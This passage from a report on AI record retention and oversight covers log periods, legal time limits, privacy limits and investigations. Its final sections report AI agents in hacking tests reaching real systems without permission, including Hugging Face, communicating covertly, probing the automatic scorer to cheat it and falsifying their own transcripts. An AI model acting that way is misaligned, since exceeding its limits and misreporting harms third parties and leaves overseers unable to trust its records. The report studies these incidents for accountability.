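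The wait before a complaint arrives also varies too much for the lender to rely on an average. If the average wait is six months and a complaint has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, about 63% of complaints arrive within six months. The lender would have to allow 18 months to receive 95% of them, which would raise the original total from 20 months to 32. Real complaints may take even longer. In the Tesla case, the victims' side first asked for the crash data four years after the crash, so either total would have been too short.

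The derivation also helps interpret the EU AI Act, whose two log articles require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The better argument is that a system for predicting default within a year has a purpose that lasts a year. Article 12 also requires logs that help the deployer monitor the system's operation, and a lender cannot properly monitor such a model after deleting the estimates it needs to compare with the defaults. The lender could argue instead that six months is ample because the model's purpose is to inform a decision that takes a few minutes. No authority can enforce the articles against credit-scoring systems before December 2027, so lenders will have to choose a period without rulings to guide them.

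### Time limits for penalties and claims

The time limit for bringing a case is a useful check on the derived retention period. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which gives the European Commission's AI Office direct supervision of certain systems. The AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement, starting from the day of the infringement or, if it continues or recurs, from the day it stops. It then has another five years to enforce a final decision.

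If a provider under the AI Office's supervision breaks the rules in January 2028 and stops the same month, the AI Office can act until January 2033. But a provider that keeps logs for only six months will have erased the relevant entries by August 2028. For the remaining four and a half years, the AI Office would have to rely on documentation, witnesses and other companies' records.

The AI Office can order a company it supervises to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, and can fine a company that disobeys. During an inspection, it can also seal records for as long as the inspection requires. But these powers only preserve records that still exist, and the Office is unlikely to issue an order before it has some reason for suspicion, by which time the log may no longer exist.

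Private claims can come even later. The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has three years to bring a claim from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, unless the person has already started proceedings. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. The limit is 25 years if the person could not sue within ten years because the injury was slow to appear.

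Suppose a program that recommends insulin doses goes on sale in March 2027. In 2033, a new glucose sensor changes the readings the program receives, and a wrong dose harms a patient. She learns in 2035 that the program may have been responsible. The three-year period starting then would end in 2038, but the ten-year limit, which runs from the sale date, ends in March 2037. The maker may therefore need the 2033 readings and recommendations about four years after recording them. A log kept for only six months would be gone before she had any reason to ask for it.

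The directive also changes what a company risks by having no evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

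The outcome is less clear when a company has already deleted the log under a lawful schedule. The company can say that it has withheld nothing because the log is no longer at its disposal. But the directive also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker of the insulin program would then want to show that the program worked correctly on the day of the injury, which is hard without the log, so early deletion can hurt an innocent company as much as it helps a guilty one.

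The directive would not help an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of some data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on their own. The applicant would have to rely on other law, often national, with its own time limits. The lender should keep its records for the longest limit that applies to the claims it could realistically face, plus a few weeks, because an applicant can sue on the last permitted day and the lender will hear of it later.

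### What it costs to keep different records

Keeping everything for the longest period would be wasteful. Suppose a large online service makes one million automated decisions a day and stores 50 kilobytes for each, or 50 gigabytes a day. Six months of records would take up about 9 terabytes, and 20 months about 30 terabytes. If storage costs €20 per terabyte per month, the longer period raises the monthly bill from roughly €180 to €610, excluding backups and staff.

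The same service's drift measurements take up very little space. If it calculates 200 metrics every hour and stores 100 bytes for each, a year's measurements take 200 × 24 × 365 × 100 bytes, or about 175 megabytes, as much as five minutes of full decision records. Ten years of measurements would fit in under 2 gigabytes, so the service has no financial reason to delete them after six months.

Even so, metrics cannot replace records of the decisions behind them. The service could preserve much of the missing information by also keeping a random 1% of the full records and a 500-byte summary of every decision. The sample would let an analyst calculate new metrics for old periods, and the summaries would show the model version, the output and the name of any reviewer. Each would add about 183 gigabytes a year.

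The sample would rarely help one person with a complaint, because it would keep only one full record in 100. The summaries cover everybody but omit most of the inputs. A service that keeps both can study long-term drift and tell someone who complains late which version decided her case and who approved it, although it may no longer be able to show exactly why the case was decided that way.

The periods in the next table are suggestions for this service, based on the purpose of each record. The size of the alert file assumes 1,000 alerts a year at 20 kilobytes each.

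| Record | Added each year | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of every decision | 18 terabytes | 20 months, or the service's own derived period | Covers outcomes, detection and most complaints |
| Random 1% of full records | 183 gigabytes | Five years | Lets analysts recalculate old figures in new ways |
| Short summary of every decision | 183 gigabytes | The longest time limit for a likely claim | Identifies the version and any reviewer |
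| Hourly metrics | 175 megabytes | The system's working life, then as long as its last alert | Show when a slow change began |
| Alerts, responses and reasons | 20 megabytes | The longest time limit for a likely claim or penalty | Show who knew and what they did |
| Baselines and metric definitions | Very little, unless they include large test sets | Until the service deletes the last figure that depends on them | Give the other records their meaning |

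The small lender's full records for 20 months take up 40 gigabytes, so storage cost hardly matters. The lender can decide how long to keep them based on how they are used and on the upper limits that data protection law sets for personal data.

Keeping old records readable is another expense of long retention periods. A lender that intends to open a file in ten years must also preserve the encryption key, a description of the file's format and software that can read it. Opening a few old files every year is a useful way to check that they can still be read.

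### Why a baseline must outlive its alerts

The August alert compares a rate of 4.9% with a baseline of 12%. If the lender deletes the January test report but keeps the alert, a later reader cannot check the 12% or tell whether the 500 files used to calculate it resembled the August applications.

The lender can calculate the earliest safe deletion date directly:

end of baseline's retention = date of the last comparison + retention period of the resulting alert

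Suppose the lender uses the January baseline for six years and keeps each alert for five. The last alert that depends on the baseline could arrive at the end of the sixth year, so the lender must keep the baseline for 11 years. That is a year longer than Article 18's ten-year minimum if the system entered service at the start of the first year. If the lender instead replaced the baseline in the third year, it would still need to keep the old one, because alerts from the first two years refer to it.

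The baseline has to include everything needed to repeat the calculation. For the population stability index, the lender needs the underlying debt-to-income ratios as well as the bins and their January shares, in case someone later disputes the choice of bins. The lender also needs the exact definition of each metric, such as whether an officer who changes only the size of a loan has overridden the recommendation.

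A short retention period can change what monitoring detects. If the lender keeps six months of logs and does not store the January shares separately, by December the oldest full month it can compare against is June. Routine deletion would then have unintentionally moved the baseline forward and hidden most of the year's change.

Some measurements depend on earlier ones. Solozobov's study of Lending Club included a cumulative drift score, which multiplies together evidence from successive years. It grows in a year when the composite drift score is above a set level and shrinks in a year when it is below. By 2018 it had reached 26.74, above the alarm level of 20. An auditor could not verify that figure if the result for any year since 2009, or the 2008 baseline data, had been deleted.

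The lender also needs to keep the January version of the model itself for as long as someone may ask it to rerun a decision made with that version. A scoring model of this kind is usually a small file. A company that rents a language model from a supplier may be unable to keep a copy, so it should keep the model's outputs and the results of its regular tests for longer.

### Separate stores for separate periods

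An organisation can enforce different retention periods more easily if it keeps long-lived and short-lived records in different places. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that does this for AI systems. An application sends the platform traces, which are step-by-step records of each request, including the model, the guardrails that ran and the time each step took. Scheduled programs delete the raw traces after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan.

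Traccia keeps its governance records in a separate database that these clean-up programs do not affect. The records include the register of AI systems, reviewers' approvals and rejections, and incidents with the action that staff took. In the paper's example, a loan-approval assistant asks a language model for a recommendation. A person then reviews the resulting trace and records a decision with any comments. The review can be kept after the trace is deleted, so the customer does not have to store every request for years to keep a record of human oversight.

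The separation can also make the surviving records hard to understand. Suppose a reviewer writes "approved, income looks consistent" beside a trace number, and the platform later deletes the trace. The review would still show that someone approved the recommendation, but nobody could see what income the reviewer had looked at or recover it from Traccia's digests of the assistant's input and output.

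A customer can avoid this by copying the essential facts into the long-lived store before the trace expires. The facts for the loan would include the income figure, the recommendation, the model version and the instructions on the reviewer's screen. Traccia can also export an evidence package, a single file that combines policy settings, run history, incidents and reviews with a digest of its contents. The lender could export one for every serious alert as soon as the alert closes. Naik and colleagues, who mostly work for the company behind the platform, illustrate it with a constructed example, so it is not yet clear how well the packages would serve a real investigator.

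How long evidence is kept should not depend on the billing plan. If the raw traces are the system's automatic logs, a plan that deletes them after 30 days could put a deployer in breach of the six-month minimum once the duty applies. A manager who switches to a cheaper plan might shorten the period without realising that this affects a legal duty. The contract should state a minimum period that a change of plan cannot reduce, and someone outside the purchasing department should have to approve any change.

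### Suspending deletion

Even well-chosen retention periods need an exception for records that someone already has reason to examine. Under a legal hold, an organisation stops the scheduled deletion of relevant records when a regulator announces an inquiry or a customer threatens to sue, and keeps them until the matter is over. The AI Office's retention order has much the same effect, but an organisation can start a legal hold sooner, on its own initiative.

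A serious drift alert is a sensible trigger for a hold. When alert 0812 goes out on 12 August, the software could automatically place a hold on the 2,000 applications the alert is based on. The hold would also cover the January baseline, the metric's definition and the two underwriters' later assessments of the 200 files. At one megabyte per application, the held records would take up little more than 2 gigabytes. The lender should include some decisions from before the alert, because drift usually begins before a measurement crosses its threshold. Records from March to July would show whether the officers' overrides had fallen gradually or suddenly.

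The hold must cover every copy. If the compliance unit suspends deletion in its archive but the software vendor keeps erasing the original traces, the lender may lose details that it never copied. The lender therefore needs to notify the vendor and any outside custodian promptly, and its contracts with them should require them to confirm that deletion has stopped.

Someone must also be able to end a hold, or temporary exceptions will gradually become permanent. The lender could review each hold every six months and release it when the alert has closed, no complaint is pending and the ordinary retention period has passed. The log should record when the hold started and ended, and the name of the person who approved each. For ordinary deletions, it should record the date, the range of entries and the rule that applied. An investigator who finds an empty month can then check whether the lender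 deleted it on schedule or during an inquiry.

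## Personal data and the limits on keeping records

Most of the records an investigator would want also describe people. The lender's log holds applicants' incomes and debts, and it shows how fast each officer worked and how often they disagreed with the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what an organisation may record about people and how long it may keep those records, even when the purpose is oversight.

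### Minimisation and storage limitation

Under data minimisation, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. *Accountability Capture* warns that organisations may be inclined to record widely at first and cut back once they understand a system better, which is hard to reconcile with both principles.

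Data minimisation applies to each field separately. The lender can calculate override rates without the applicants' bank statements, and review times without recording what was on the screen every second. The choice is harder for some fields, such as debt-to-income ratios. If the lender stored each month's ratios as a list without application numbers, an analyst could still recalculate the population stability index with different bins, but could no longer check whether officers override less often for heavily indebted applicants. The lender has to decide whether it needs that check before it stores the ratios.

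It is hard to say how long is "necessary", but the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs helps. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen argues that the minimum gives organisations a clear justification for keeping logs that long. The argument is sound, but the minimum covers only automatic logs, so it does not justify an extra copy in an engineer's test folder. Where data protection law sets a different period, that period applies instead. The lender also cannot rely on the minimum before December 2027.

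From the seventh month, the lender needs its own reason to keep the records. The 20-month period derived from its loans would qualify, but a general feeling that the data might be useful one day would not. The lender should write down a reason and a period for each type of record, because a reason to keep estimates for 20 months may not justify keeping payslips that long. It can keep monthly totals indefinitely if they identify nobody.

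### Access and erasure requests

Under the GDPR, a refused applicant can get a copy of her own data, normally within a month. For the March refusal, the copy would include the model's estimate, the recommendation and any remark the officer wrote about her. The lender may have to mask details about other people. Officers can also ask for the records of their own overrides.

She can also ask the lender to erase her data. The lender may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim, so a request in May need not destroy the evidence about March. It is harder to justify keeping copies that serve neither purpose, such as one in a marketing file. If the lender is about to delete data that she needs for a claim, the GDPR lets her ask it to keep the data and stop using it for other purposes.

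Erasure is harder in systems that use language models. Darapaneni and colleagues, who write mainly about Indian law, say that it must cover the original document, the fragments the system split it into for searching, the numerical codes for those fragments, and any stored answer or summary based on the document. They say most organisations have no record of which fragments relate to which person. Erasure also does not extend to a model trained on the data, because methods for removing data from a trained model are still at the research stage. They therefore advise against training on personal data by default. If the lender's income agent has read a bank statement, deleting the statement may leave a summary of it in the second agent's memory.

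Erasing personal data can create apparent drift. Suppose the lender erases the records of 100 of August's 700 refused applicants at their request, and none of the 1,300 approved applicants asks for erasure. The share of refusals in the surviving records falls from 35% to about 32%, though the lender's decisions have not changed. The lender can avoid this by calculating and storing the monthly totals before it processes any erasures.

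### Keeping structure and dropping content

Keeping a complete trace of every request creates a large new store of personal data. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a way to reduce it, using the example of an insurer whose AI assistant wrongly tells an employee that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. To find the cause, the insurer must know which clauses the assistant retrieved. The trace can identify those clauses without copying their text, which is already in the insurer's document store.

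Their scheme has three rules:

- **Keep the structure.** The trace retains identifiers, versions, scores and outcomes, and a hash replaces the text.
- **Keep content only for certain outcomes.** The text stays if the system's controls blocked the output or sent it to a reviewer, or if the output became a record. An output becomes a record when someone stores it outside the session, sends it to a person or system that did not request it, or relies on it.
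- **Let content expire sooner.** The structure lasts for the period the law requires, while the content has a shorter period that starts when the output becomes a record.

They would also restrict who can read the traces. Users could see their own traces and auditors could see everything, but engineers would see only operational figures. The system would log who read each trace.

The table applies the division to one of the lender's applications, with content expiring after 20 months and structure after the last likely claim.

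| Part of the record | Treated as | What the lender loses when it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, estimate, recommendation, decision | Structure | Proof of what the model recommended and who decided |
| Income, debts and type of employment | Content | The means to recheck the estimate or recalculate how applicants changed |
| Bank statements and payslips | Content | Proof that the income figure matched the documents |
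| Officer's written reason for an override | Content | Any explanation of the disagreement |

The lender departs from the scheme by keeping the estimate itself, which it needs to measure drift. The structure is still personal data, because an application number can be traced to an applicant, so the structure needs its own deletion date.

Following the rule about outcomes exactly would do little to reduce what the lender keeps. Officers rely on every recommendation, so every one becomes a record. The rule would mostly remove discarded drafts from the income agent and applications that people abandoned halfway.

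Suppose the lender went further and kept content only for refusals and overrides. In a month like August, that would remove roughly 60% of the content. But only approved applicants can default, so when loans went bad a year later, the lender would know what the model had estimated for those borrowers but not what they had earned or owed. A regulator would also be unable to compare approved applicants with refused ones. Chappidi and colleagues cite a similar loss in a British court case about police face recognition, where deleting the images of people the system had not recognised, to protect privacy, made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

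Keeping a random sample recovers some of the lost information. If the lender also kept content for one in five approved loans, it would have records for 260 loans a month. At a 5% default rate, that would give it about 13 defaults a month to study, or about 156 a year. Darapaneni and colleagues propose the scheme but do not test whether an investigator could reach the right answer from a reduced trace.

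### The New York Times and OpenAI

A company can also lose control of its deletion schedule when someone sues it. The New York Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright and allege that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word. They wanted users' conversations as evidence, but OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May, Wang (2025) noted in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI had still not said whether it had done this or would do so without an order. So she directed it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including those that users or privacy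 laws required it to delete.

Three days later Wang declined to reconsider, though she left OpenAI free to ask again. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to narrow the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. This inference about motives was not a finding that deleted chats contained more copied text than others.

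OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or companies whose agreements meant OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

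OpenAI's duty to set aside new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, wherever the requests came from.

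OpenAI preserved the chats but said in October that it would not hand them to anyone "at this time". The dispute over disclosure was about a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample, and in December she refused to reverse her decision, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports.

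OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the news organisations' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, could matter to their allegation. It wanted to search the sample itself and hand over what it found. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), Stein rejected this proposal on 5 January 2026 and held that Wang had given enough weight to privacy. Identifying details are removed from the logs, and a protective order restricts what the parties may do with them.

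OpenAI's figure is a serious argument that the sample is disproportionate, since almost all of the 20 million conversations are irrelevant to the case. But a search by OpenAI, the defendant, would have let it choose the evidence against itself. Only an unfiltered sample can show how often copying occurs, which may even help OpenAI if copying is rare.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she left open whether to impose sanctions. The older logs are useful in much the same way as a baseline, because later ones show the model's behaviour only with the filter in place.

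Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a company that logs everything for debugging and never deletes it may later have to produce it all in court. The case supports their warning, since OpenAI had nothing to preserve for companies whose data it never stored. The case is also a reason to store records so that one group can be separated from another. If OpenAI had offered in January to set aside particular accounts, as it did in October, Wang might have settled for a narrower order.

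### Anthropic's degraded responses

At Anthropic, privacy rules limited who could read the records. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
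- **Stray characters.** From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
- **A compiler fault.** A change made at about the same time exposed an error in the software that prepares the model's code for its chips. It could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic says the controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

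Privacy was one of several causes of the delay, and Anthropic does not estimate how many days it added. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic describes its reliance on noisy tests as the more fundamental failing. A company may also be more comfortable mentioning strict privacy controls than weak tests, although Anthropic admits to both.

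Detecting the three faults required different amounts of conversation content. A log of each request's length and server type should have been enough to reveal the misrouting, without any conversation text. It would also have shown that the overall rate understated the harm to some users. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. To detect stray characters, software could check each answer as it left the system and store only a yes or no. The compiler fault was much harder to detect because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so engineers needed real examples and the exact settings.

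Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also asked users to report bad answers, which gives engineers conversations they can examine. Similarly, the lender could let an officer who suspects a fault flag a file. An engineer could then read that file for a week, and the lender would log the access.

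### What logging does to staff

The lender's records also cover its officers, and knowing this may change how they work. The best available evidence is the survey by Chappidi and colleagues. They recruited 400 working professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. After a short screening questionnaire, they invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to take the full survey, until they had 100 full responses from people in 21 countries.

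In all, 87 respondents said their organisation automatically records information about its system. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or took documentation more seriously. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

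These figures are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. If the 100 respondents were a random sample, the 23 would imply a true rate of between roughly 16% and 32%, but they were paid volunteers from one website whose experience was self-reported. Most had five years of it or less. Each answered for a whole organisation, where successful evasion is hard for colleagues to notice. Respondents also judged for themselves what counted as "positive", with no measurement before and after. The account of reversed data comes from a single unverified comment. It shows one way an audit could fail, and a lender can easily guard against it by comparing the figures on the day of the audit with those from a few weeks before and after.

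Forty-seven respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which helps explain the resistance. One wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". An officer at the lender has a practical reason to worry. If she overrides the model's refusal and the borrower defaults, the mistake is recorded under her name, whereas an officer who follows the model can blame it.

Logging overrides by name could therefore cause some of the fall that the lender is trying to detect. Suppose the officers' disagreements in the January tests had no consequences for them, and the lender began to log names in February. Part of the drop from 12% to 1% might then be a response to the logging. The lender should record the date it told staff about the logging, as it would record a new model version. It could also introduce named logging in half of its teams first and compare the two halves.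 If each half handled 1,000 files in the following month and the override rates were 12% and 8%, chance would be an unlikely explanation unless one or two officers accounted for the gap.

The lender can also give staff less reason for fear. It could replace staff numbers in the log with codes and leave the key with the compliance unit. Managers would see figures only for teams large enough to hide individuals and would not use them in appraisals, so an officer would not have to explain a routine disagreement with the model at her next pay review. The compliance unit would look up a name only for a specific complaint or inquiry, and the log would show who had asked for it and why. A regulator could therefore still find out who approved a particular loan.

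## What investigators have done with the records

Suppose an applicant complains to the financial regulator in March about a loan that the lender refused on 20 August. The regulator's investigator wants to know whether the officers' weaker checking affected the refusal, and what the lender knew at the time. He would normally take six steps:

1. He fixes the time of the decision. The letter carries the date 21 August, but the officer refused the loan at 16:40 the day before. He also converts every record to one clock, because the software logs in UTC and staff write emails in local time.
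2. He establishes which version was in force: the January model, the 10% approval line and version 5.1 of the officers' screen. Otherwise he might examine the system that the lender runs in March, with its 8% line.
3. He rebuilds the sequence by searching for the decision identifier. The software estimated an 11.6% probability of default and recommended refusal, and the officer agreed after opening the file for 20 seconds.
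4. He looks for the first warning. The lender's first alert came on 12 August, but overrides had been falling since spring, and an officer may have mentioned it in a meeting in June.
5. He identifies who received the warning. The deputy head of model risk acknowledged the alert eight days before the refusal, though the officer may never have heard of it.
6. He compares the response with what the lender's rules and the law required at the time.

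In the last step, the investigator has to set aside what people learned later. The deputy met the deadline for acknowledging the alert, and the result of the blind sample arrived six days after the refusal, so the investigator cannot blame her for ignoring it on 20 August. But one reason she wrote down for keeping the model in use was that the lender could reopen refusals. Without that August record, the investigator could not ask whether anyone reopened this refusal once the sample had confirmed the problem.

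### A proof drill for one refused loan

Before a complaint arrives, the lender can test whether its records would support such an inquiry. In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager writing in a personal capacity, proposed a "proof drill" in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review. Staff from several departments get one recent case and a limited time to assemble a short file of timestamped records and approvals that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The table shows the file's four parts for the August refusal.

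| Part of the file | What the lender should produce | A gap the drill might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Application, estimate, recommendation, officer's decision and any edits, each with its time | The log has the final decision but not the recommendation |
| System in force | Model version, approval line, screen version, and who approved each change | Nobody saved the screen layout |
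| What the decision relied on | Income figure and credit report, with their sources | The credit agency has corrected its entry and the lender kept no copy |
| Who was responsible and what followed | Officer's name, the month's override rate, alert 0812, the deputy's reason and the second reviews from 1 September | The reason is in the mailbox of someone who has left |

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some work, adjusted to the risk. The drill applies only where a model's output changes a consequential step. Staff may redact sensitive data or show it under controlled access, as long as the reviewer can still check the evidence.

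Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap that a named person should fix before a retest. Failure doesn't prove wrongdoing. Passing is also limited evidence, because a complete file can describe a bad decision or contain a false entry.

One case also reveals little about the others. If the lender could not reconstruct 10% of its decisions, a drill on one random case would miss the problem nine times out of ten. Twelve monthly drills would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of finding at least one such case. Someone outside the model team should choose the cases and sometimes pick one from 18 months ago, because a recent case doesn't test whether the records survive until a complaint arrives. Bouzoukas gives a hypothetical example but no results from an organisation that has tried the method.

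### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several warnings before then.

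| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an unsanctioned message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert about unusual activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator's control, took the service offline and preserved its storage. Tests resumed on 7 July |
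| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders investigated and stopped the test |

The record therefore existed two weeks before the intrusion, and staff had read part of it. But OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's account supports that reading for 27 June, when responders investigated but the test continued.

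The June response is harder to compare with what OpenAI required, because the company's account of that day cites no rule on when staff had to stop a test. OpenAI is now writing rules that link the severity of an incident to a response and specify who may pause an activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which OpenAI's review of the sycophancy update did not do.

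OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since one had reached staff on 27 June.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI identified the intruder from its own records alone. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and an address belonging to OpenAI. From this match, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

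Outsiders could also read an account based on Hugging Face's separate record. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face published a technical postmortem, which one of its writers took as evidence that the agent was exploring what it could do rather than trying to break things.

The agents' transcripts, which are step-by-step records of their actions and written reasoning, contained another warning. OpenAI already had software to monitor such reasoning, but had mainly used it on employees' coding tools rather than on research tests. When staff later reviewed old transcripts, they found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their tasks had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply, a change that monitoring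 only the overall rate would have missed.

### METR's six days with the transcripts

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

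The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and reading them all in those six days would have meant 72 a day for each person. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Even careful readers could misunderstand the messages. For example, the investigators thought one recurring word referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

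METR said its early datasets were incomplete. OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts for the third visit, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. METR also had to reconstruct timestamps, which may contain small errors.

Some agents had also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which would be about 90 transcripts if the rate held for all 1,300. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors saw. The two findings may concern different logs, since METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. To check which parts of a transcript were accurate, a future investigator would need a separate record of the commands that actually ran.

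OpenAI and METR also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Both explanations involve cheating on the test, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to manipulate the scorer.

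OpenAI set the scope of METR's review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR therefore provides detailed evidence of what the agents did in July but no independent account of how staff handled the June alert.

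OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a company's remedies would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such an investigation would need training records from well before the incident.

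### Anthropic's stored test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure led the company to search its own records. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, staff began reviewing 141,006 stored test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They found suspicious transcripts and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

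Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them when it published its account three days later. Neither of the two had detected the activity, and without Anthropic's transcripts they might never have known about it.

Anthropic had kept the evidence, in some cases for three months or more, without noticing what it contained. The company accepts that it and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Monitoring the logs during the tests would also have helped reveal the problem sooner.

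Reading a random sample would probably have missed the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. If staff had read 1% of the runs at random, they would have had about a 6% chance of selecting at least one of the six. An automatic check for any internet connection would have been much better suited to finding them, because nobody intended the tests to have internet access.

Even someone reading the right transcript might have misunderstood it. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, and in one test the imaginary target company shared its name with a real website. A reader who also believed the test was isolated could easily have mistaken the real company for the imaginary one. The network configuration, which was not in the transcript, showed which company it was.

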